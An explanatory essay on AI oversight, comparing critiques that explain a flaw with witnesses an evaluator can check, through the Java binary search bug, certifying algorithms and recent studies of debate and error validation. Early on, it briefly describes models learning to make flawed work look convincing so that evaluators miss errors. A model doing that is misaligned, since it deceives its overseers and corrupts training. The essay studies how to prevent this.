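# Teaching an evaluator to understand a flaw versus giving evidence the evaluator can check

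## What are the two ways to convince an evaluator that an answer is flawed?

An AI critic is a system that looks for flaws in another AI system's work and reports them to whoever must judge that work. That work is the *answer*, such as a program, a proof, a factual claim or a plan. The *evaluator* is the person, or the weaker model standing in for a person, who must decide whether the answer is good. A *critique* is the critic's report that the answer is flawed, along with any support the critic gives.

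One way to convince an evaluator that an answer is flawed is an *explanatory critique*, which is meant to make the evaluator understand why the answer is wrong. The other is *checkable evidence*, which lets the evaluator confirm the flaw with a short procedure, without understanding the whole answer. For example, the evaluator might run a program on an input that makes it crash, or look up a passage that contradicts a claim. The concrete thing the evaluator checks, such as the input or the passage, is the *witness*.

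### Why evaluators need a critic

Evaluators matter because developers train models on their verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's outputs, and training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Some developers use a second model to do the scoring. Automatic tests can often replace both kinds of evaluator in programming and mathematics, but developers still rely heavily on expert labels and model ratings for work such as creative writing or the design of experiments (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight of today's systems ultimately depends on human judgement, and warns that training passes on to the system the mistakes people make under time pressure.

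Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because a wrong rejection only withholds a reward, while a wrong acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) described a possible result, in which models learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss. Using a model as the evaluator does not remove the problem. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a system trained against a judge that has no reference solution can learn to make incorrect answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

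When a critic points out a possible flaw, the evaluator can assess that specific criticism instead of searching the whole answer for errors. The evaluation method in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) relies on this difference, on the ground that "it suffices to recognize, when shown, that something specific is wrong".

How easily an evaluator can recognize a flaw once it is pointed out depends on the flaw. A misspelt name on page 300 of a report is hard to find but easy to confirm, so a critic only needs to point to it. OpenAI tested its critiques on summaries of short texts, which people understand well and can evaluate in about ten minutes, and most flaws in those summaries are probably easy to confirm too. A *deep flaw* is one that the evaluator could not confirm by reading the answer, because it lacks the necessary concepts or skill. A flaw that is deep for a newcomer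 may therefore be plain to a specialist. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) predicts that more of the evaluator's work will involve deep flaws as models improve and produce proofs, plans and code that people or weaker models cannot fully verify.

### One bug, two critiques

Binary search is a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, `lo` and `hi`, that bracket the part of the list where the item could be. It looks at the element halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. A list of a billion elements takes about thirty rounds. Most programmers compute the halfway position as `(lo + hi) / 2`.

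That line is mathematically correct, but computers commonly store such positions as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. When a sum goes over that limit in a language like Java, it wraps round, which in effect subtracts 4,294,967,296 (2 to the power 32). For example, if `lo` is 1,500,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, both numbers fit, but their sum of 3,500,000,000 becomes −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and no list has an element at a negative position.

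A critic that wanted the evaluator to understand this might write:

> The program stores positions in 32-bit integers, which cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647. In a long list, `lo` and `hi` can both be under that limit while their sum is over it. The sum then wraps round to a negative number, so the midpoint is negative too, and the program tries to read an element that does not exist. Computing the midpoint as `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` avoids this because it never produces a number larger than `hi`.

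A critic that wanted to spare the evaluator the lesson might write:

> An array has 2,000,000,001 bytes, all 0 except for a 1 in the last place. A search for the 1 between `lo` = 1,500,000,000 and `hi` = 2,000,000,000 should return 2,000,000,000, but the program crashes at index −397,483,648.

To be convinced by the explanatory critique, the evaluator must accept several claims about the machine and follow an inference from them. Someone who has never heard of integer limits must first learn about them, and must also check that nothing elsewhere in the program prevents the overflow. Checking the critique with the witness takes about two gigabytes of memory and a few seconds. The evaluator must still accept that the input is fair and that 2,000,000,000 is the *expected result*, meaning what a correct answer should have produced on the test. Without an expected result, a test cannot fail. The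 *remaining understanding* is whatever the evaluator must still grasp to use a piece of checkable evidence.

A witness shows a flaw only if a caller could produce its values. These two numbers arise only when the caller asks to search part of the array, and the witness is valid because Java's library offers such a search. A search that starts from the whole array overflows before it reaches them. Its first midpoint is 1,000,000,000, so `lo` moves up to 1,000,000,001 and the next sum overflows.

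Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, recounts in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the faulty line was in the library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Jon Bentley's binary search in *Programming Pearls* (1986) had the same bug, and nobody noticed it for two decades, although Bentley had proved the code correct and tested it. Bentley had himself remarked that the first binary search appeared in 1946, but the first one that worked for every list length appeared only in 1962. Bloch commented that very few correct versions had ever appeared, at least in mainstream languages.

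Bentley and Bloch both knew about overflow. Bentley describes the line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two positions, which is true of the ordinary whole numbers people use in proofs. Tests didn't expose the bug either, since it needs a list of about a billion elements, which was inconceivable in the 1980s. The flaw was hard for these experts to notice but easy for them to understand, and one sentence was enough to convince them. But the episode is evidence against treating the feeling of understanding as a safe basis for a verdict. Even after diagnosing the bug correctly, Bloch proposed a faulty fix for C and C++, which he corrected in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of a signed overflow undefined.

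### Understanding, checking and trust

An evaluator who accepts either of the two critiques does so for a reason about the program. An evaluator can also accept a critique out of *trust*, believing it because of who made it, without understanding the flaw or checking the evidence. In practice, this may be the most common reason evaluators accept critiques.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examines how far a novice can reasonably trust either of two experts who hold opposite opinions, when the novice cannot become an expert before having to choose. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

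A novice who hears an argument can become justified in believing its conclusion by seeing that the premises are true and support it. Goldman calls this direct justification, and it is what an explanatory critique aims at. He thinks it usually fails because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true, and because the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can still use the argument indirectly. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. This inference is about the speaker, so it is a form of trust, though the novice has a reason for it. Goldman calls it a delicate matter, since a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than a real authority.

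Numbers mislead in a different way. Write X for "the first expert believes the claim" and Y for "the second expert believes it". The weight of their agreement, on the usual probabilistic account, is the ratio

P(X and Y, if the claim is true) / P(X and Y, if it is false),

which equals

[P(X, if true) / P(X, if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) / P(Y given X, if false)].

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one believes, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so the second opinion adds no evidence. It also adds none whenever the second expert is just as likely to follow the first on a false claim as on a true one. Goldman was writing about gurus and their disciples, but the argument applies equally to critics built from one model. Ten copies that share a blind spot and agree that a proof is wrong give an evaluator little more evidence than one copy does.

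Goldman ranks track records as perhaps the best of the five because novices can check them. In the year 2000, the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun on 22 April 2130 in Santa Fe, New Mexico, is esoteric, and ordinary people could only guess whether it is true. On the day itself, anyone in the street in Santa Fe can check by looking up, so the statement becomes *exoteric*, open to people outside the field. Similarly, a car owner who could never have named the right treatment for a broken engine can watch a mechanic apply it and hear the engine start. Someone who is repeatedly right about such matters must have knowledge that the novice lacks, and the novice can establish this without acquiring that knowledge.

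A witness, such as a failing input, turns a claim that only an expert could assess into one the evaluator can check, just as the eclipse does for the astronomer's prediction, but without the 130-year wait. Goldman's novice uses the eclipse to judge that the astronomer is reliable and then believes the astronomer on other questions, so those beliefs still rest on trust. By contrast, an evaluator who runs the failing input checks the claimed flaw itself, so a working counterexample is enough even if the critic has a poor record.

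An evaluator can still end up trusting a critic instead of checking its claims. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems with a critic's help, and the critic improved verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the judge summarised them like testimony and checked less than it did without a critic. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell from the experiment whether reduced checking or inaccurate critics explain why the critic didn't help. Five pairings is also a small sample.

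Lawyers have long had a version of this dispute, with a jury as the evaluator. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the American jurist Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors could judge between two experts when experts were called only because the jurors weren't competent in the matter. Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller named the two options in the title of their 1993 article, "The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?" Under deference the jury adopts the expert's conclusion, while under education the expert teaches the jury enough to reach its own.

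Allen (2013), in *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence*, argues for education. He describes trials as mostly educational events, in which whoever decides the facts should be able to understand the evidence and reason from it. Allen (1994) had already answered Hand's objection in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*. He granted that in many cases jurors would literally have to go to school, perhaps for months, but he found it much harder to think of a case that they could not be taught to understand. He also thought it inconsistent for courts to relax their demands when the subject is technical, since they insist that jurors learn the matter for themselves in plenty of nonscientific disputes that take months to explain. American courts nonetheless still defer to experts a good deal. From 1923 to 1993, as Goldman notes, the governing test for admitting scientific testimony was whether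 its method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision replaced that test but kept general acceptance as one of four criteria and made peer review another.

Allen's case for education is about what is possible, but for an evaluator of AI answers the difficulty is more the time education takes. A court can spend months on one dispute, but an evaluator who labels answers all day can't, and for many flaws the instruction would take far longer than the original task. The comparison with courts is also limited because, as Allen (2015) stresses in *A Note To My Philosophical Friends About Expertise And Legal Systems*, courts have to consider governance and the organisation of trials as well as what makes for true belief. Running a program in front of the jury to show that it crashes is neither deference nor education.

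### From bare verdict to witness

A critic can give much or little support for the claim that an answer is flawed. The table orders the main forms of support by how much each relies on the evaluator's trust or understanding, using the binary search as the example. A *located error* identifies the exact step the critic says is wrong, but the evaluator must still judge that step.

| Form of critique | Binary search version | What the evaluator has to do |
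|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "This program is wrong." | Trust the critic, or redo the work |
| Explanation | "Large positions can overflow when the program adds them." | Follow the reasoning and find where it applies |
| Located error | "The fault is in the line that computes the midpoint." | Judge that one line |
| Witness | The array, the range and the crash | Run it and compare with the expected result |

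Real critiques usually combine explanation with evidence the evaluator can check. A user who reported the Java bug in May 2004 provided both, and the report is still in the tracker of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source Java project. The user identified the cause (overflow), quoted the faulty line, proposed a one-character repair and listed other parts of the library with similar faults. The report also includes an eight-line program that builds an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes with a 1 in the last place and searches for that 1. The expected output was 1099999999, but the program crashed at index −1064671149.

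Here the witness and the explanation support each other, because anyone who follows the explanation can predict the index at which the program crashes. Every element but the last is 0, so the search keeps raising its lower bound, to 550,000,000, then 825,000,000, and after five rounds to 1,065,625,000. In the sixth round the program adds 1,099,999,999 to this and gets 2,165,624,999, about 18 million over the limit. The sum wraps to −2,129,342,297, and half of that, rounded down, is −1,064,671,149. A crash at exactly this index is strong evidence that overflow was the cause, whereas a crash alone would show only that something was wrong.

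A second report of the same bug, Buchholz's *Arrays.binarySearch does not work for arrays larger than 1<<30*, does not trace it through to the crash. Buchholz quotes the faulty line, explains the overflow and suggests the same repair, but he writes that the negative midpoint "probably" gives undefined results and that he has not tested whether the repair is enough for such huge arrays. His report is enough for a Java programmer, but an evaluator who did not know the language would have to take his word for it. Even an input that crashes the program shows only that it crashes, not what is to blame. According to *A Survey of Binary Search*, people kept arguing after Bloch's article about whether the fault lay in the algorithm or the integer type.

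The form of a critique matters commercially as well, since somebody has to pay for the evaluator's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer at OpenAI that was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. They want it to raise only those findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

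An evaluator given only a verdict has a lot to verify, because it has to reconstruct the flaw. A failing run can leave very little to verify, but not always. When the Java developers wrote a permanent test for the binary search bug, the full-size version needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory for byte arrays and 13 gigabytes for arrays of objects, so Buchholz (2006), in *Big.java*, left it off by default. Unless someone asks for the full size, the test builds arrays of 1,071 elements, and the faulty code would pass on those.

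## What makes evidence checkable without understanding the answer?

Suppose an answer contains the claim that 91 is prime. A critic can refute it with the witness 7 × 13. To check this, the evaluator only needs to do one multiplication and know that a prime has no divisors besides 1 and itself. The witness also shows that the answer missed the factor 7.

The critic could instead point out that 2^90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91. The evaluator can check this by hand in a few lines. 2^12 is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1. 2^84 is the seventh power of 2^12, so it also leaves 1, and 2^90 = 2^84 × 2^6 leaves the same remainder as 2^6, which is 64. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. If 91 were prime, 2^90 would therefore leave a remainder of 1. The evaluator can conclude that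 91 is not prime without being given a factor.

This is unnecessary for 91 but useful for large numbers. A computer can do the power calculation on a 600-digit number in well under a second, but for many numbers of that size nobody has a practical way to find the factors. So a witness can prove that a flaw exists without showing where it is, even if the critic doesn't know its location.

Each witness needs a rule that links it to the claim. For 7 × 13 the rule is the definition of a prime, and for the remainder it is a theorem that many evaluators have never met and must learn or take on trust. How much an evaluator must understand therefore varies a lot with the kind of evidence. But both rules apply to prime numbers in general, so an evaluator who accepts one can use it to check a witness against any claim that a number is prime, without following the reasoning in the answer.

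### Certificates

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computing effort problems take, has a precise version of this idea. Take a yes-or-no question about some input x, such as "Is this claim false?" The question has short *certificates* for "yes" if there is a fast checking procedure R such that

the answer for x is yes ⇔ some short w makes R(x, w) true.

Here x is the claim under attack, w is the witness and R is the check. "Short" and "fast" mean that the length of w and the running time of R grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. The definition doesn't limit how hard w can be to find.

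An organiser has to divide 10,000 delegates between two halls so that no two enemies share a hall. The answer being evaluated is that this can be done. The critic says that Ann is an enemy of Ben, Ben of Cleo, Cleo of Dan, Dan of Eve, and Eve of Ann. If Ann goes into the first hall, Ben must go into the second, Cleo into the first, Dan into the second and Eve into the first, with Ann. The same conflict arises if Ann starts in the second hall. The evaluator looks up five entries in the list of enemies and can ignore the other 9,995 delegates.

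Mathematicians draw the delegates as points and the enmities as lines, and call the result a *graph*. They ask whether two colours are enough for every line to join points of different colours. The five delegates form an *odd cycle*, a ring with an odd number of points, and two colours are not enough for any odd cycle, for the same reason. Every graph that cannot be two-coloured contains an odd cycle, so a critic who correctly claims that a graph needs more than two colours can always offer an odd cycle as evidence, if it can find one. Of these two facts, the evaluator needs only the easier one, that an odd cycle rules out two colours.

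### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* returns, with every output, a witness that the output is correct. In the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn's example of two-colouring a graph, a conventional program outputs only yes or no, whereas a certifying one also outputs a colouring with each yes and an odd cycle with each no. Mehlhorn traces the concept back to al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication. He says that he and Stefan Näher were the first, in 1995, to make it the design principle of a large software library, LEDA.

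LEDA's developers had a practical reason to return evidence with each answer. The first releases included a test for whether a graph is *planar*, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) recounts that the test declared some planar graphs non-planar, a bug that went undetected through two years of intensive use. When the rewritten test answers yes, it also returns a crossing-free layout. When it answers no, it returns part of the graph that is a stretched copy of one of two small graphs, neither of which can be drawn without a crossing. The user can check the layout or the stretched copy without knowing how the test works.

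Abdulaziz and colleagues write the requirement as

φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y),

where x is the input, y the output and w the witness. φ is the condition the input must meet, W is the check, and ψ is the property a correct output should have. They call this implication the *witness property*, and it is the rule that links witness to claim. *GraphTrials* (2024), which is about proofs that people can check by looking at a picture, adds that the implication must itself have a simple proof, and concedes that this condition is vague. What counts as simple depends on the evaluator.

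The check can also be faulty. LEDA's developers thought their checking programs were so simple that their correctness was evident. One of them checked *matchings*, which pair up points joined by lines so that no point is in two pairs. Mehlhorn and several colleagues later tried to prove this checker correct with a proof assistant, software that verifies formal proofs step by step. They found that it never tested whether the pairs were lines in the graph, so a faulty program could have passed even if it paired points that no line joined. Still, there is much less to get right in a checker than in the program it checks. This checker is less than a page long, while the matching program has 330 lines, and its description and proof run to more than 20 pages. The group estimated that verifying the matching program would take several person-years.

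### Convincing an evaluator who learns nothing else

A false claim that a graph cannot be three-coloured can be refuted by showing a colouring. For a false claim that a graph *can* be three-coloured, nobody knows a kind of short refutation that always exists, and most theorists believe there is none. Some false claims may therefore have no short refutation, even in a subject where everything is exactly defined.

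Three-colouring also shows how little an evaluator can learn from a conclusive check. Suppose an answer states that a graph with 100 lines cannot be three-coloured, and a critic has a colouring but wants to keep it secret. The critic randomly swaps the three colours, so that every red point might become green, and locks each point's colour in its own box. The evaluator picks any line, and the critic opens the boxes at its two ends so the evaluator can see whether the colours differ. They repeat this many times, and the critic reshuffles the colours and fills new boxes each time.

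A critic with no valid colouring has at least one line whose ends fail the test, so an evaluator who picks at random catches it with a probability of at least 1/100 in each round. The chance that a bluff survives k rounds is at most

(1 − 1/100)^k,

which after 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000. A critic who does have a colouring reveals nothing about it, because all the evaluator ever sees is two different colours at random, and it could have produced those by rolling a die. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof*. In practice, encryption takes the place of the boxes, and the proof depends on the assumption that nobody can break it.

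The evaluator ends up almost certain that the answer is wrong but knows no more than before about how to colour the graph. Ordinary witnesses give more understanding than this, but less than a full explanation. A practical drawback is that a record of the session convinces nobody else, since anyone could forge one by deciding in advance which lines to pick. A developer who audits an evaluator's verdicts months later can rerun a failing input, but cannot recheck a session of this kind.

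### A witness, a verifier and a budget

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* carries the idea over to AI answers written in ordinary language. Its aim is to rank models on mathematics questions for which people can no longer supply a reliable answer key. It calls a domain *witness-admitting* if incorrect answers have witnesses that a judge can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. The judge, or *verifier*, has a budget B and a procedure

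Check(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved},

which takes a witness w against an answer a to a question q. "Unresolved" means that the verifier could not decide. The definition requires the verifier to be *sound*, so that it never upholds an invalid witness. A sound verifier may still miss a good one. Soundness is a stipulation here, and whether human or model judges meet it is a question for experiment.

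A critique can make one of three types of claim:

- **Incorrect:** the answer contains a specific error, and the witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction.
- **Ill-posed:** the question itself is defective, for example because it has two incompatible readings that lead to different answers.
- **Obscure:** the answer leaves out or blurs so much that the verifier cannot check it within the budget, and the witness is the gap.

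An upheld claim that an answer is obscure does not prove the answer false, but the protocol still counts it against the answer. The answering model is therefore responsible for producing something that others can check.

In the protocol, one model writes a question and its own answer. Any other model may critique them, and a single upheld critique removes the question. Another model then answers the question, and the writer either accepts that answer or submits a critique with a witness. After an optional debate of up to five turns a side, models that had no part in the exchange vote on the critique. A unanimous vote is final, and people decide the other cases. The writer wins if the verdict upholds a claim that the answer is wrong or obscure, or if the other model fails to answer. Ill-posed questions are dropped. A statistical model similar to the one used for chess ratings then turns the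 wins and losses into scores.

The experiment ran eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 44 areas of mathematics. Its ranking of the models as answerers agreed well with their results in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85). Replacing the human judges with any one of the models, even GPT-3.5, hardly changed the ranking (correlations of at least 0.97). Yet GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, according to a stronger model used in place of an answer key.

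This is weaker evidence than it looks that weak judges can settle claims about work they could not do, because the disputes were lopsided. The models on the panel upheld 566 critiques unanimously, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people. After the people ruled, critics had won about 96% of disputes. A judge that upheld every critique without reading it would have agreed with nearly all the final verdicts and would probably have produced nearly the same ranking, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether weak judges can spot a bad critique.

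It also provides little evidence about evaluators who do not understand the subject. The human judges all had a master's degree or doctorate in computer science or mathematics, could consult any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. Checking many of the witnesses also required some understanding, because the paper counts an algebraic mistake in a particular step as a witness, which only locates the error. In one dispute, the critic objected that an answer on operator theory had mistaken the Hilbert–Schmidt norm for the trace norm. A judge cannot check this by running code and has to know both definitions. Five of the six model judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted that the critique was incorrect, although the reasons it gave supported the critique.

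### When no witness turns up

Dividing 3^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 91 were prime, because 3^6 is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, and 3^90 is the fifteenth power of 3^6. A critic that tried only the number 3 would therefore find nothing wrong with the false claim that 91 is prime. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 54 would show that the claim is false when tested this way. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, is harder to identify as composite, because every base that shares no factor with it leaves a remainder of 1 when its 560th power is divided by 561.

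A valid witness proves that an answer is flawed, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the answer is correct. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* therefore calls an answer "critique-resilient" instead of correct when critics find no valid witness against it, and defines the term relative to a particular set of critics, a verifier and a budget.

An unsuccessful search can still be evidence, and its weight depends on how good the critic is. Let f be the probability that the answer is flawed before the search, and d the probability that the critic produces a valid witness if it is flawed. If the verifier never upholds an invalid witness, then after a search that finds nothing

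P(flawed) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)].

Suppose a flaw has a prior probability of f = 0.5, and a search would find it with probability d = 0.9 if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 9%. With d = 0.2, it falls only to 44%. Evaluators seldom know d for deep flaws, because measuring it requires a set of flaws already confirmed by other means.

The experiment with eight models gives an indirect estimate of the errors its critics missed. If two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A stronger model found such contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. The paper interprets this as a sign that critics miss fewer errors as models improve. That may be right, but two strong models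 that make the same mistake do not contradict each other, so the low rate could also leave out errors they share.

### Judging a proposed error instead of a whole solution

Reviewers with more AI-generated solutions than they have time to check need a filter that rejects as many bad ones as possible while keeping almost all the good ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, OSVerify. A model, the proposer, reads the whole solution, then splits it into parts and those parts into smaller ones, looking for errors at each level. A separate model call, the validator, gets the problem, the full solution and one proposed error, and labels the error unreal, minor or substantial. The validator judges each error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" votes for any one error reaches a threshold.

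The research-level test set had 94 solutions to 20 problems. People had labelled 35 of the solutions valid and 59 invalid. The model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because people labelled the solutions, while another model audited the proposed errors to determine which were real.

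It is fairer to compare complete filters, scoring both against the human labels. The baseline filter has the model judge the whole solution 16 times and counts the votes to reject. With false rejections held to 5% of valid solutions, voting rejected 36% of the invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 58%. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the baseline at 36%, which fits the earlier point about critics built from one model.

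Nie and colleagues translate these rates into work for the reviewer. The average number of reviews for each valid solution kept is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)],

where p is the share of candidates that are valid, TNR (true negative rate) is the share of invalid ones the filter rejects, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects. Take p = 0.1 and FNR = 0.05. Voting gives 1 + (0.9 × 0.641) / (0.1 × 0.95), or about 7.1 reviews. OSVerify gives 1 + (0.9 × 0.420) / (0.1 × 0.95), or about 5.0. With no filter, the reviewer would read 10.

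The value p = 0.1 is an assumption about how rare good solutions are in practice. In the test set itself p was 0.37, and the saving depends heavily on it:

| Share of candidates that are valid (p) | Reviews with no filter | Reviews with voting | Reviews with OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (the test set) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 67.8 | 44.8 |

The test set had only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows just one false rejection, and the experimenters chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to report results. On easier competition problems, they also ran a test with the threshold chosen on separate solutions. With a target of at most 5% false rejections, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. This makes it less likely that the gain comes only from tuning the threshold to the test solutions.

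The validators in these experiments were models, so the review counts are calculations and don't measure experts' time. The validators also saw the whole solution, and they judged errors that had already been located, not witnesses. The results support the view that confirming a specific error is easier than finding it, but the experiments didn't test evidence that an evaluator can check without understanding the work.

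In one case from their data, a proof about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, relied on the claim that every cut runs the full width or height. Expert annotators had marked the proof valid. The witness against it is a drawing in which the top half is left whole and the bottom half is cut into two pieces side by side. No three pieces share a corner, and the vertical cut stops halfway up. Anyone can check the drawing, but seeing that the rest of the proof depends on the false claim takes some reading. The drawing refutes the proof but not the theorem, which may still be true. Similarly, when the group ran OSVerify on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found expert-confirmed mistakes in all of them, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

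## What must the evaluator still understand to use a test or counterexample?

Like the drawing that refuted the rectangle proof, every witness leaves the evaluator something to understand.

Psychologists who study groups have a theory that bears on this. *Demonstrability* is the degree to which one person who has the right answer can convince others who don't. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

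- The group agrees on a system of concepts, verbal or mathematical, for dealing with the problem.
- The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise a right solution when someone shows it to them.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show it.

An arithmetic puzzle meets all of these conditions for most adults. The question of which of two novels is better does not, because readers share no system for settling it. Fok and Weld (2023) apply the idea to AI advice in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify what the AI recommends.

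The theory concerns groups in which somebody is right. An evaluator has no such guarantee about its critic, so it has to recognise a bad demonstration as well as a good one. With a test or counterexample, the remaining understanding comes down to four questions:

1. What was the answer supposed to do?
2. Is the expected result right?
3. Did the check run what the critic says it ran?
4. Does the failure matter?

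### What the answer was supposed to do

One task in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python programming tasks, is to chart monthly sales for several products, with shading to show the standard deviation. The shading could be a band around each product's line or a single band around the average of all products. When Elasky and colleagues had two models debate the task, one drew the single band and the other drew a band for each product. The tests require a band for each product, so the single-band program always fails. Rerunning the tests can't settle which chart the task called for, so the evaluator must decide that before calling the failure a flaw.

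Elasky and colleagues then had language models audit the whole collection, and the models flagged 57% of the tasks. The most common fault, with 552 findings, was a description with two or more reasonable readings. These counts are rough because models did nearly all the judging, but the audit independently flagged nine of the ten publicly reported bugs that the group compared it with.

### Whether the expected result is right

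Software testers call the source of expected results an *oracle*, and the difficulty of obtaining one the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues, sorts oracles by where they come from. A formal specification can supply one, or testers can derive one from documentation or an earlier version of the program. Some failures need no special oracle, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. Otherwise, a person has to judge the output. The binary search bug was easy to recognize because it made the program crash. If a program returns a plausible but wrong number, the evaluator needs some other way to tell that the number is wrong.

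The description of another BigCodeBench task asks for a series with one entry for each day in a range, including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten entries. But the test calculates the expected length by subtracting one date from the other, which gives nine. Two models concluded that the answer was ten, and both failed the test. Elasky and colleagues repaired the task by changing the description to match the test, though they could as easily have changed the test. The failing run doesn't show whether the test or the description was wrong.

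In an earlier experiment on the unrepaired tasks, judges who read a debate endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, while judges who saw only the program endorsed 30%. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to faulty descriptions and tests, so many of those endorsements may have been right.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well people can judge a model-written expected result. An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. At the end of a program, it can describe what a correct output looks like for every input. The experimenters paired each of 26 short Python functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, all written by language models. An assertion counted as incorrect if it raised an error on at least one correct output. Each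 of 86 programmers judged ten assertions and was told to assume that the function itself worked.

One of the functions takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. With shorter names, its incorrect assertion is

`result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])`

Suppose `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], so the correct result is [1]. The assertion builds a list of every element of `a` that is also in `b` and occurs exactly once in the result. Both 1s in `a` pass this test because the result contains a single 1. The assertion then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error, even though the function returned the correct result. The count appears to remove repeats, but it doesn't because it counts in the wrong list.

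Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised it as incorrect. The correct assertion for the same function requires the result to be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only elements that are in both lists. Of those who saw it, 92% recognised it as correct. It is still a weak test, because a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

This was the most lopsided of the functions. Overall, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the checks that would fail a working program. If half of the assertions a reader sees are incorrect, as in this experiment, the probability that an accepted one is correct is

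0.739 / (0.739 + 0.510) = 0.59.

Confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the verdict was right or wrong, and programming experience did not predict accuracy. People who correctly rejected an assertion took 123 seconds on average, while people who wrongly accepted one took 97.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment describing them. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly, although Kaufman and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that they would. Comments that omitted one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact comments. These incomplete comments also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, but Kaufman and colleagues describe that comparison as anecdotal.

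In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was incorrect, they worked through a concrete example on which it failed, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A critic could supply such an example. The lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would probably have helped more than a description of the assertion, but the experiment did not test this. It also used short functions and older models, and it was designed to study comments, so the gap between correct and incorrect assertions was an unplanned finding.

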